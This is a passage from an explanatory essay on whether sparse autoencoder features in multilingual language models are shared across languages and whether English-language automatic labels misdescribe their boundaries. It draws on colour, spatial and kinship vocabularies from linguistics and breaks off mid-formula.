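# Shared features in multilingual language models and the language of the labels that describe them

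## Features, automatic labels and word meanings

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. Researchers find directions in the model's internal activity, called features, that are active on some inputs and not others. Some features respond to the same meaning in several languages. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers usually have another language model write a short English description of it.

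A feature might be active on texts about light blue things and inactive on texts about dark blue ones. If its English description is "blue", that fits everything that activates the feature, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect the feature to respond to navy uniforms. Russian has separate everyday words for the two shades, so a Russian description might have been accurate. To find out whether English descriptions do go wrong in this way, and whether descriptions in other languages would catch the errors, one first needs to know where features and their descriptions come from.

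### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of $n$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation, $\mathbf{x}$. The individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because most neurons are active in several unrelated contexts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it assigns them to directions that span many neurons.

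A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, the dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The dictionary has $m$ features, many more than the $n$ numbers in the activation, but for any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Training looks for the directions that make the following quantity small on average:

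$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a more direct way to get sparsity, an operator that keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

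That objective does not refer to meaning or words. Whether an SAE learns a feature for light blue depends on whether the feature helps to reconstruct activations with few active features. The result also depends on the training run. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites earlier work in which nominally identical training pipelines produced different feature sets. So "the model's feature for light blue" means a feature in one SAE's dictionary.

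### Extension, boundary and overlap

The extension of a feature is the set of inputs on which it is active. Because a text has many tokens, applying this definition to whole texts requires a convention. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a feature as active on a passage if its activation is above zero at any token, whereas Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looks only at the last token. These conventions can give the same feature rather different extensions.

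A description, or label, has an extension too: the inputs to which it applies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) turned this into a test by reading a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the labelled concept. The boundary is the line between inputs inside an extension and similar inputs outside it. In the imagined case the feature's boundary runs between sky blue and navy, and the label's runs somewhere between navy and purple. Over most of the world's text, which doesn't mention colour at all, the two extensions agree perfectly. (A boundary at zero is also a simplification. A real feature might be strongly active on sky blue, weakly on royal blue and silent on navy, and a one-word label loses the gradation as well.)

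One can also start from a text and ask which features are active on it. Call that set $F(s)$ for a text $s$. The overlap of two texts, or Jaccard index, is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on either:

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 3, 8, 15 and 21, and its Russian translation activates 8, 15, 21, 40 and 52. They share three of the six features in total, so the overlap is 0.5. Identical sets give 1, and sets with no features in common give 0.

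An overlap of 0.5 means little by itself, since any two sentences may share features for punctuation or sentence structure. Karne therefore compares the overlap between sentences in different languages or scripts with the overlap between unrelated sentences. The index only counts features, so a high value doesn't help determine whether one of the shared features covers blue or light blue.

### How a feature gets its label

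Labelling 131,000 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use an automatic method. It comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They released labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features and made it much cheaper, and later work has used their pipeline. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) ran it on text in 15 languages and labelled 540 language-specific features for about $50.

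In the pipeline's first step, Paulo and colleagues ran the model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a corpus similar to those used to train language models, and recorded where each feature was active.

Next, a language model called the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, writes the label. For each feature, it received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and an instruction to describe the common pattern briefly. The feature is active in all 40 excerpts, so those for the imagined feature would mention clear skies and faded jeans but no navy uniforms. "Blue" is a good summary of that evidence, and an explainer working in Russian would have received no excerpts about navy uniforms either.

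A feature's label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. The original method uses the texts with the strongest activity, and Paulo and colleagues show how this can go wrong. From its strongest examples, one feature got a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from across the whole range of activity gave a wider label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the feature with 93% accuracy, against 74% for the first. For another feature, the wider sample did worse. The strongest examples gave a label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while the wider sample gave a confused label about prepositions and articles that was barely better than chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores. Before attributing a misplaced boundary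 to English, then, one would want to know how much the label changes when the explainer gets different English examples.

To find out whether a label is any good, a second model, the scorer, receives the label and some fresh texts and predicts where the feature is active. Bills and colleagues asked for a predicted strength at every token and took the correlation with the true strengths. That is simulation scoring, and it is expensive. Detection scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, is simpler: the scorer looks at a whole excerpt and answers yes or no. With $y_i(c)$ as the truth about whether feature $i$ is active on excerpt $c$, $\hat{y}_i(c)$ as the scorer's answer, and $C_i$ as the set of test excerpts, the detection score is the share of right answers:

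$$DS_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{c \in C_i} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i(c) = y_i(c)\}$$

Paulo and colleagues tested each feature's label on 100 excerpts where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activity range, and 100 where it was inactive. The median score was 0.74 or 0.76, depending on the corpus, compared with 0.51 for a label chosen at random. The typical label is therefore informative, but a scorer using it still misjudges about one excerpt in four.

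A third method, fuzzing, marks certain tokens in each excerpt and has a language model judge whether the marks fit the label. Its scores need careful interpretation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. A rule that ignores the label and only checks whether the middle token is marked reached 0.979 balanced accuracy, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and under a more cautious reconstruction the rule scores 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the models' 0.838. Detection shows no marks, so it avoids this particular problem.

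### Hard negatives

The main weakness of detection for questions about boundaries is that the inactive excerpts are usually random. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive excerpt can be about anything. For the imagined feature, it could be a recipe or a court report. A scorer would correctly reject the recipe whether the label was "blue" or "light blue", so the two labels get almost the same score.

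A hard negative would separate them. This is a text that closely resembles those on which the feature is active, but on which the feature is silent. Here it is the navy uniform. Researchers have several ways of finding such texts. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the software that grew out of the Paulo pipeline, describes a search for inactive texts that are close in meaning to the active ones. The software can also show the explainer some of these texts, so that it can use the contrast when writing the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, chose negative sentences by similarity and found them better at falsifying labels, which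 tend to be too broad.

McCann examines the same weakness by looking at the labels. In a collection of 722 features from two small models, 82.1% share their label with at least one other feature, and 101 have the label "plural nouns". Human experts wrote these labels, which average about three words, so people write vague labels too. Some of the repetition is harmless, because the 101 features come from many layers and two models, and several may well have the same function at different depths. But within one dictionary, a shared label is a sign that the label may be too vague. McCann proposes finding the features whose activity overlaps most with a given feature, then testing whether that feature's label lets a scorer separate texts that activate only that feature from texts that activate only the overlapping one. If "blue" fits both a light blue feature and a dark blue one, the scorer has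 to guess and the score falls to about 0.5.

### Having a word and having a phrase

A language lexicalizes a concept when it has an established single word or fixed expression for it. English lexicalizes blue but describes light blue with an ordinary phrase, formed like "light green", while Russian has a separate word for light blue. German has a single word, *übermorgen*, for the day after tomorrow. English speakers have no difficulty making appointments for that day, even though they use a phrase to name it.

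So an English label can describe a boundary that English has no single word for. At most, the missing word makes the right label less likely when an explainer has to be brief. The prompt in Paulo and colleagues does ask for concise descriptions, and they say that shorter ones are generally more useful. But "light blue" is only one word longer than "blue". If an explainer stops at "blue", it seems more likely that its examples contain no dark blue to rule out, or that "blue" is the category that comes most readily in English. The label would be the same in either case, but the first problem calls for better examples and the second perhaps for another language.

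OpenAI raised the possibility that a neuron might represent a single concept that "humans don't understand or have words for", in which case switching the label to Russian would not help.

### Where English can enter

English could shape the label "blue" at three points. The first is the language model's own training text. Karne cites figures from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, in which English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. A model that learns mostly from English might form a single feature for all shades of blue, and "blue" would then be the correct label for it in any language.

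The SAE's training text may also affect which features it learns. Even if the model distinguishes light from dark blue, a dictionary trained on text where the distinction hardly matters may have no feature for it. There is some evidence that dictionaries reflect their training corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary were never active on their RedPajama sample, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. The smaller dictionary had fewer rarely active features, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data.

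The explainer comes last. It may receive mostly English examples, and it writes its answer in English. Changing the label language could correct an English bias only at this stage. If a feature in the model or the dictionary itself follows English word meanings, a Russian explainer that describes it as a light blue feature is wrong.

### Coverage failures and boundary errors

A label can fail to match its feature in two ways, which need different tests. In a coverage failure, the feature does not activate on its labelled meaning when that meaning appears in another language or script. Karne describes a feature in Gemma-3-27B labelled "Olympic athletes". It is active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters. It is inactive on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic letters, although the two scripts convert into each other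 letter by letter. The label needs a note on the range of text over which it holds, which a better term for Olympic athletes would not provide.

A boundary error occurs when a label covers a different set of cases from the feature, which can happen within any single language. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop'" is too broad because it covers every active text (high recall) but also many inactive ones (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. The problem has been known since the method was introduced. Bills and colleagues credit a team member with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that labels were too broad.

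One can detect a coverage failure by keeping the meaning fixed and changing the language. This also needs a comparison within one language, because features can fail to activate on relevant texts even in English. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but whose sensitivity was zero, meaning that they did not activate on new texts written to activate them. For three of the eight, the problem may be how those texts began. Detecting a boundary error requires changing the meaning slightly within one language, such as from sky blue to navy. Translation alone will not reveal this error, because a sentence about a light blue sky could activate the imagined feature in ten languages out of ten, and the label "blue" would pass every time.

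## Features that respond to the same meaning in several languages

A multilingual model could have separate features for blue things in English, Russian and Korean text, or one feature for all three. Researchers call the single feature shared, multilingual or language-agnostic, but they use these words for claims of quite different strength. Three tests help distinguish these claims.

In the activity test, researchers translate a text and check whether the feature is active on every version and inactive on unrelated text. In the removal test, they delete the feature from the model's activations and check whether the model gets worse in every language. In the transfer test, they switch on a feature found in one language while the model is processing another, and check whether the output changes as the feature's meaning would predict. For example, a feature for light blue found in English text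 would pass the transfer test if switching it on in the middle of a Russian sentence about a car made the model describe the car as light blue in Russian.

The tests get harder to pass as they move from checking whether a feature is active, to removing it, to switching it on in another language. A feature can be active on every translation without affecting what the model writes, and a feature whose removal does harm in every language may have a different function in each. The ranking isn't strict, because if a model has two features with the same function, removing one may do no harm even though switching it on in another language works. A feature is language-independent in the full sense if it responds to a meaning whichever of the tested languages expresses it, and has the same effect in each.

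### Activity on translations

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku has features shared across English, French and Chinese. The researchers found them with a cross-layer transcoder. This tool is closely related to the SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of the model's components instead of reconstructing a single activation.

The activity test used paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. The researchers recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the overlap in active features between a paragraph and its translation, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

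In the first and last layers, the features were highly specific to one language, while in the middle layers translations had much more in common. This fits a simple picture in which the early layers turn the tokens of a particular language into something more abstract and the final layers turn the result back into tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, and the gain was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. That detail matters because English and French have an alphabet and thousands of similar words in common. A feature for the letters "nation" would be active on both versions of a paragraph about nations, but not on the Chinese one. (Karne controls for spelling in another way, by comparing Serbian in its two alphabets.)

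*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports the same division between layers in models its researchers trained on different mixtures of languages. The models had nearly identical representations across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in the later layers.

Counting over whole paragraphs is lenient, because a "shared" feature might be active on the word for "river" in English and on the word for "fish" in Chinese. Comparison with unrelated paragraphs wouldn't reveal this, because both versions of the paragraph mention the river and the fish, while few other paragraphs do. More generally, features may look meaningful without reflecting anything a model has learned about language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse methods found "interpretable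 features" even in untrained models.

Overlap can also understate sharing, because some features indicate which language the text is in. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using parallel sentences in ten languages. They scored each feature $s$ for each language $L$:

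$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is its mean activation on the other nine languages. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 was strongly active on Chinese and hardly active on the other languages.

Features specific to one language respond to the preceding text as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues took sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish beginning than it did alone, and activated the feature for its own language less strongly. The effect was larger for French, perhaps because French resembles Spanish.

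So two translations will differ in some features even if all the features for their meaning are the same. In the earlier example of an English sentence and its Russian translation, the three features active on only one sentence might mark English or Russian. The sentences would then share all their meaning features but still have an overlap of only 0.5.

A feature can also be active in several languages but strongly influence the answer in only some of them. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in three languages. They report that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The researchers traced these steps for each prompt in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on the way to the answer,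 and pruned it to keep the most influential features. Of the 27 features in the groups they treated as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning may exaggerate this difference, because a feature just below the cut-off in one language is removed from that graph entirely.

### Removing a feature

Deng and colleagues ran a removal test on their language-specific features. To remove one, they subtracted the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction:

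$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is that direction scaled to length one. They then measured the change in the model's loss, which rises when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Removing the top two features for a language raised the loss on that language far more than on the others.

The features did not separate the languages perfectly. Removing French features barely affected Japanese in any layer but noticeably harmed Spanish in some. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, which accounts for some of the damage. This overlap is possible because the score is based on average activity, so a feature that is much more active on French and Spanish than on the other eight languages can rank highly for both.

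In some layers, removing two French features together also harmed French more than the two separate removals combined. Testing features one at a time could therefore lead someone to conclude that each is unimportant when the pair is essential. It can also lead them to overestimate a feature's importance, because a dictionary has too many directions for them all to be at right angles, and subtracting everything along one direction also removes a little of its neighbours.

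The broadest of these removal tests on shared features concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. Using annotated sentences in those 23 languages, they trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, in each language. The probes were simple classifiers that predicted the concept from activations in the model's middle layer.

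They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe. Suppose a feature has activation $a$ on a sentence and $a'$ on a reference input, and $m$ is the probe's output. The simplest estimate of the feature's effect is the slope of the output multiplied by the change:

$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that takes the slope at ten points between the two inputs. For each probe, they kept the 32 most influential features and compared these sets across languages.

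The overlap reached 50%, which for two sets of 32 means about 21 features in common. It was higher for concepts that more languages have, such as number, and largely similar in the two models despite their very different training text. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. The features for different grammatical concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so it seems unlikely that the same few features matter for every grammatical question, though the comparison is loose because 50% is the top of a range. Some concepts did share many features. Masculine gender and singular number had 40.6% of their features in common, presumably because many languages mark both in a single ending or pronoun. A label that mentions only one of the two may be wrong about such a feature in any language.

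Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. This reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of shared features accounts for most of what the probes can detect.

But the researchers built the probe, and the model does not use it. These numbers show that shared features carry grammatical information, but not whether the model uses that information when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues report that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

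They trained the SAEs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, then tested how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means the performance with the activation deleted, Llama's SAE scored 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. An SAE like this may lack features for grammar peculiar to Chinese, which would make the features it does have look more widely shared than the model's own representations are.

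*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how features influence the model's own output. It studied features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that become active as the model starts a translation, varying the language of the prompt, the source and the target. In each model, more than 20 features were frequently active in every setting, so they passed a version of the activity test, but nearly all of them had small or inconsistent effects when the researchers amplified or removed them. One feature in each model had the expected effect in all 23 language settings, raising an automatic score of translation quality when amplified and lowering it when removed. Selecting features by activity alone would therefore have been wrong for roughly nineteen candidates in twenty.

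Removing parts of a model can also show what happens where two grammars differ. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for English and Chinese in *The Same but Different*. They worked with attention heads and feed-forward layers, which are built-in parts of the network and much larger than SAE features.

One study first tested a task that is nearly identical in English and Chinese. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the attention heads that mattered for the English version also tended to matter for the Chinese one, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with only 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. The shared heads also had the same functions in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other name.

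The other task was to repeat a verb in a different tense, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." The English verb needs an ending here, but the Chinese verb stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, both versions depended on attention heads that copy the verb. Removing these heads lowered verbs in the model's ranking of possible next words by an average of about 200 places in Chinese, and past-tense verbs by about 140 in English. The last few feed-forward layers mattered only for English. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present form about 47% of the time, down from about 97%. In Chinese, the correct verb was the top prediction about a quarter of the time, with or without those layers. The model used shared parts to copy the verb and added English-only parts for the ending.

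Zhang and colleagues also examined two separate models, GPT-2 small for English and a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. Both had learned largely the same procedure for the "Susan and Mary" task. Two languages can be processed in the same way without sharing any components, so a multilingual model might contain two similar mechanisms, one for each language. To rule that out, one has to show that the model uses the same component in both languages, as Zhang and colleagues did for BLOOM.

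### Moving a feature to another language

Researchers at Anthropic split the "opposite of small" task into an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language, and changed each in turn.

To change the operation, they took the features for synonyms from an English prompt. They then suppressed the features for opposites in the English, French and Chinese prompts and switched on the synonym features instead. The model answered with a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. To change the operand, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat from an English prompt containing "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. To change the output language, they replaced the features in the early layers that indicate the language of the text, and the model gave the same answer in the new language. (Deng and colleagues could also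 switch the language in which open models continue a text, usually in more than 80% of attempts, by using language-specific features to decide where to intervene.)

Features that the researchers identified in English had the predicted effect in Chinese, which is stronger evidence than any amount of shared activity, even if English still has some advantage as the model's default output. But the synonym swap only worked because the researchers set the features to six times their natural activation. Ordinary text never puts the model in that state, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what the features normally do. However, the swap started to take effect at about four times the natural activation in all three languages, and Chinese would probably need a stronger push if these were basically English features. The researchers also changed whole groups of features at once, so the result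 doesn't establish that any single feature is language-independent.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether changing a single shared feature could alter a translation, such as by putting a present-tense sentence into the past. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation, using 64 examples in each setting. One feature was often enough, though not for every concept, and the change rarely affected other grammatical properties. The researchers had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some attempts produced nonsense. The need to adjust it by language weakens the claim that a feature has the same effect in each.

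Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided artificial strengths by exchanging values that the model had produced itself. They had five small models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model got right in all six. Suppose a model has solved the same problem in German and in Chinese. Let $S$ be the set of features active at a certain point in both solutions. The researchers replayed the German solution with the Chinese values for those features:

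$$f_j^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} f_j^{\text{Chinese}} & \text{if } j \in S \\ f_j^{\text{German}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the shared features are interchangeable, the model's prediction of the next token should hardly change. Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they diverge. They also recorded how often the most likely token changed. With ordinary SAEs, which represent each activation with up to 128 active features, the averages were:

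| Share of features in common | Features exchanged | KL divergence | KL divergence per feature | Top prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 15 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 15% |
| 15–60% | 53 | 0.43 | 0.008 | 28% |
| Over 60% | 114 | 1.58 | 0.014 | 33% |

The last row consists almost entirely of layers from Gemma-3-4B, where the languages shared 87–96% of their active features. Swapping 114 features is bound to disturb a model more than swapping 15, but the disturbance per feature was also highest in this row. In one Gemma layer, swapping in values from a completely different problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem. The shared features in that layer apparently contained little information about which problem the model was solving.

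The most consistently shared features may explain this. Many were active on the full stop or colon around the final answer, and one was active on the verb that introduces it ("is", *ist*, *es*). Several languages do share these features, but they have little to do with the content of the sums and could push the overlap between any two solutions close to 100%.

Bogdanov and Huang trained a second kind of SAE, with an added reward for giving similar features to the same problem in every language. By a standard geometric measure, which compares how two languages arrange the same set of activations, the languages became more alike at nearly every layer. However, the features became more interchangeable between languages at only 39 of the 78 layers. They became more interchangeable at all 25 layers in the two Qwen models and less interchangeable at all 16 in Gemma. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest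 rise in similarity, but its features became more interchangeable at only 7 of 17 layers. Training can therefore make a dictionary look more multilingual without making its features work any better across languages, and high overlap in such a dictionary would partly result from how the researchers trained it.

Language may not account for all of the disruption. The researchers matched points in two solutions by counting tokens back from the end, and fifty tokens from the end the German solution may be in the middle of a number while the Chinese one has reached a verb. Two different English solutions to the same problem would presumably disrupt each other too. Comparing them would show how much of the effect comes from wording alone, but the experiment had only one solution per problem in each language, a limitation Bogdanov and Huang acknowledge. All five models had at most 4 billion parameters,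 and Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models share more across languages.

### Clear cases and boundaries

The translation, removal and transfer tests all use clear cases, so a feature that passes all three could still have its boundary almost anywhere.

In the swap from "small" to "hot", features taken from an English prompt led the model to the right opposite in French and Chinese. English speakers use "hot" for both a stove and a chilli, whereas French speakers would normally call the stove *chaud* and the chilli *piquant*, and Chinese also has separate words. The swap would have worked whether the features respond only to temperature or also to spicy food, because nothing in the prompts involved food. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the same features on sentences about mild and spicy curries. The removal test has the same gap, because deleting a feature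 for temperature, or a broader one that includes chillies, could do equal harm on sentences about stoves.

Words with the same meaning can have different grammatical genders in different languages. The word for "moon" is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*), so a feature for masculine gender should be active on the German word and inactive on the French one. Such a feature could be influential in all 15 languages that Brinkmann and colleagues tested and still respond to words for different things in each. A label could describe the feature's shared grammatical function, but not a shared meaning.

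Zhang and colleagues found that the heads that promote past-tense verbs in English also promote Chinese verbs with the particle 了, which commonly marks an action as complete. Completed actions are usually in the past, but in a sentence like "I'll come tomorrow once I've eaten", Chinese can use 了 for the eating although it hasn't happened yet. If those heads treat that verb like an English past tense, "past tense" is the wrong description of them, and ordinary pairs of translated sentences about yesterday would never reveal the error.

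A transfer test can help show how broad a feature's meaning is if the output language draws a finer distinction than English. For example, a feature labeled "blue" might represent only light blue. Switching it on in an English sentence would produce "blue" in either case. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, so if switching the feature on in a Russian sentence consistently produced the word for light blue, that would be evidence against the label "blue". The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a feature can be active on a wider range of texts than its effect on the output suggests. One would still need to check whether the feature is active on text about dark blue things, such as navy uniforms.

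## How languages divide the same domain into words differently

The worry about the label "blue" arose because Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. Such differences between languages are common and take several forms. To compare two languages, linguists pick a domain, such as colours or relatives, and treat each language's words as dividing it into cells. Each cell, the range of things a single word covers, is called a lexical category.

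In the simplest mismatch, one language uses a single word for a range of things that another language divides among several words. The Russian words for blue are usually described this way. *Goluboy* covers the lighter blues and *siniy* the darker ones, and both fall entirely within the range of English "blue". A translator working from English into Russian has to choose between the two words, while one working from Russian into English can drop the distinction.

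Two categories, $A$ and $B$, can also partly overlap, so that $A \cap B$, $A \setminus B$ and $B \setminus A$ all have members. Each word then covers some things that the other leaves out. Adding an adjective to the English word can exclude the things that only it covers, but can't add the things that only the other word covers.

A language may also have no established word for a category that another language names. Often, it instead divides that category among several words. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) point out that Russian has no single word for all the blues, which makes the title of their paper, *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, hard to translate.

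Treating words as separate cells is an idealization, because words overlap (navy is also blue), many have several senses, and speakers of the same language disagree about borderline cases.

### Colour

In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared the basic colour terms of different languages. These are common words like "red" that apply to any kind of object and don't name a shade of another basic colour. Their work led to a theory that languages have two to eleven basic colour categories and acquire new ones in a partly fixed order. The World Color Survey later collected colour names from speakers of 110 mostly unwritten languages. Many of these languages group colours in the same ways, although speakers of a single language often disagree.

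Berlin and Kay noted that Russian may have a twelfth colour category. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) lists other languages with two basic blues, including Ukrainian, Italian, Turkish, Greek, Thai and Japanese. The linguistics blog post *Color vocabulary and pre-attentive color perception* instead groups Japanese with English, as a language without a simple word for each blue. Deciding which words are basic evidently takes some judgement, so counts of colour categories are less certain than they look.

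English has separate words for blue and green, but some languages use one word for both, which linguists translate as "grue". Such languages are common in the tropics. BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* reports a suggestion that bright sunlight there yellows the lens of the eye and makes the two colours harder to tell apart, which could explain the shared word.

The Russian words also don't divide "blue" as neatly as textbooks suggest. *Goluboy* is less saturated as well as lighter, and Russian speakers use it for the greyish fur of some cats and for pigeon feathers. They are more likely than English speakers to describe light blue eyes as grey. "Light blue" is a good translation of *goluboy* for most purposes, but the two don't cover exactly the same things.

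### Fit and containment

The standard example of a clear crossing is the set of Korean verbs for putting things together, which Melissa Bowerman and Soonja Choi made well known through their research on how children learn spatial words. In English, a thing is put *in* something that contains it and *on* something that supports or carries it. The Korean verb *kkita* covers fitting two things together tightly, whether or not one contains the other, and other verbs cover looser arrangements.

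| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette into its case | put in | *kkita* |
| Ring onto a finger | put on | *kkita* |
| Apple into a bowl | put in | *nehta* |
| Cup onto a table | put on | *nohta* |

A Korean speaker groups the cassette with the ring, while an English speaker groups it with the apple. The two languages sort the same four actions by different properties, and each marks a property that the other doesn't, so neither makes finer distinctions. English can express the Korean grouping with a phrase such as "fit tightly together", but "put in" isn't a coarser version of that grouping.

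Spatial words also vary only within limits. *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought* (2019) describes work that explains both the common patterns and the differences in spatial categories by a single principle, that vocabularies tend to make communication efficient. Researchers have tested this idea in most detail on words for relatives.

### Kinship

Colours shade into one another, but relatives are separate people, so we can list exactly which relatives a word covers. English has one word for an elder and a younger brother, and many languages have two. Words in two languages can also overlap only partly. In Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, a woman has different words for her mother's mother and her father's mother, and she and her mother's mother call each other by the same word. That word therefore covers only some of the people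 English speakers call grandmothers, as well as some grandchildren.

Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012) compared the kinship terms that 487 languages use for 56 relatives in two family trees, one for a female speaker and one for a male. They found 410 different systems, and the most common occurred only six times. These systems vary widely, but they are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{55}$ that are logically possible.

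Kemp and Regier proposed that real systems balance two demands. A system should be simple, which they measured by the smallest number of rules needed to define all its words from basic notions such as "parent" and "female". English needs 15 rules, while Northern Paiute needs 24. A system should also be informative, so that a listener can tell which relative the speaker means. If $p_i$ is the probability that a speaker needs to mention relative $i$, and $K_i$ is the set of relatives that share a word with $i$, the information still missing after the speaker has said the word is

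$$c_i = -\log_2 \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K_i} p_j}$$

An English speaker who says "my grandmother" and is equally likely to mean either one leaves the listener with a choice between two people, so $c_i = -\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ bit. A separate word for each grandmother would reduce this to zero, at the price of another word to learn. The cost of the whole system is the average over all relatives, weighted by how often people mention them:

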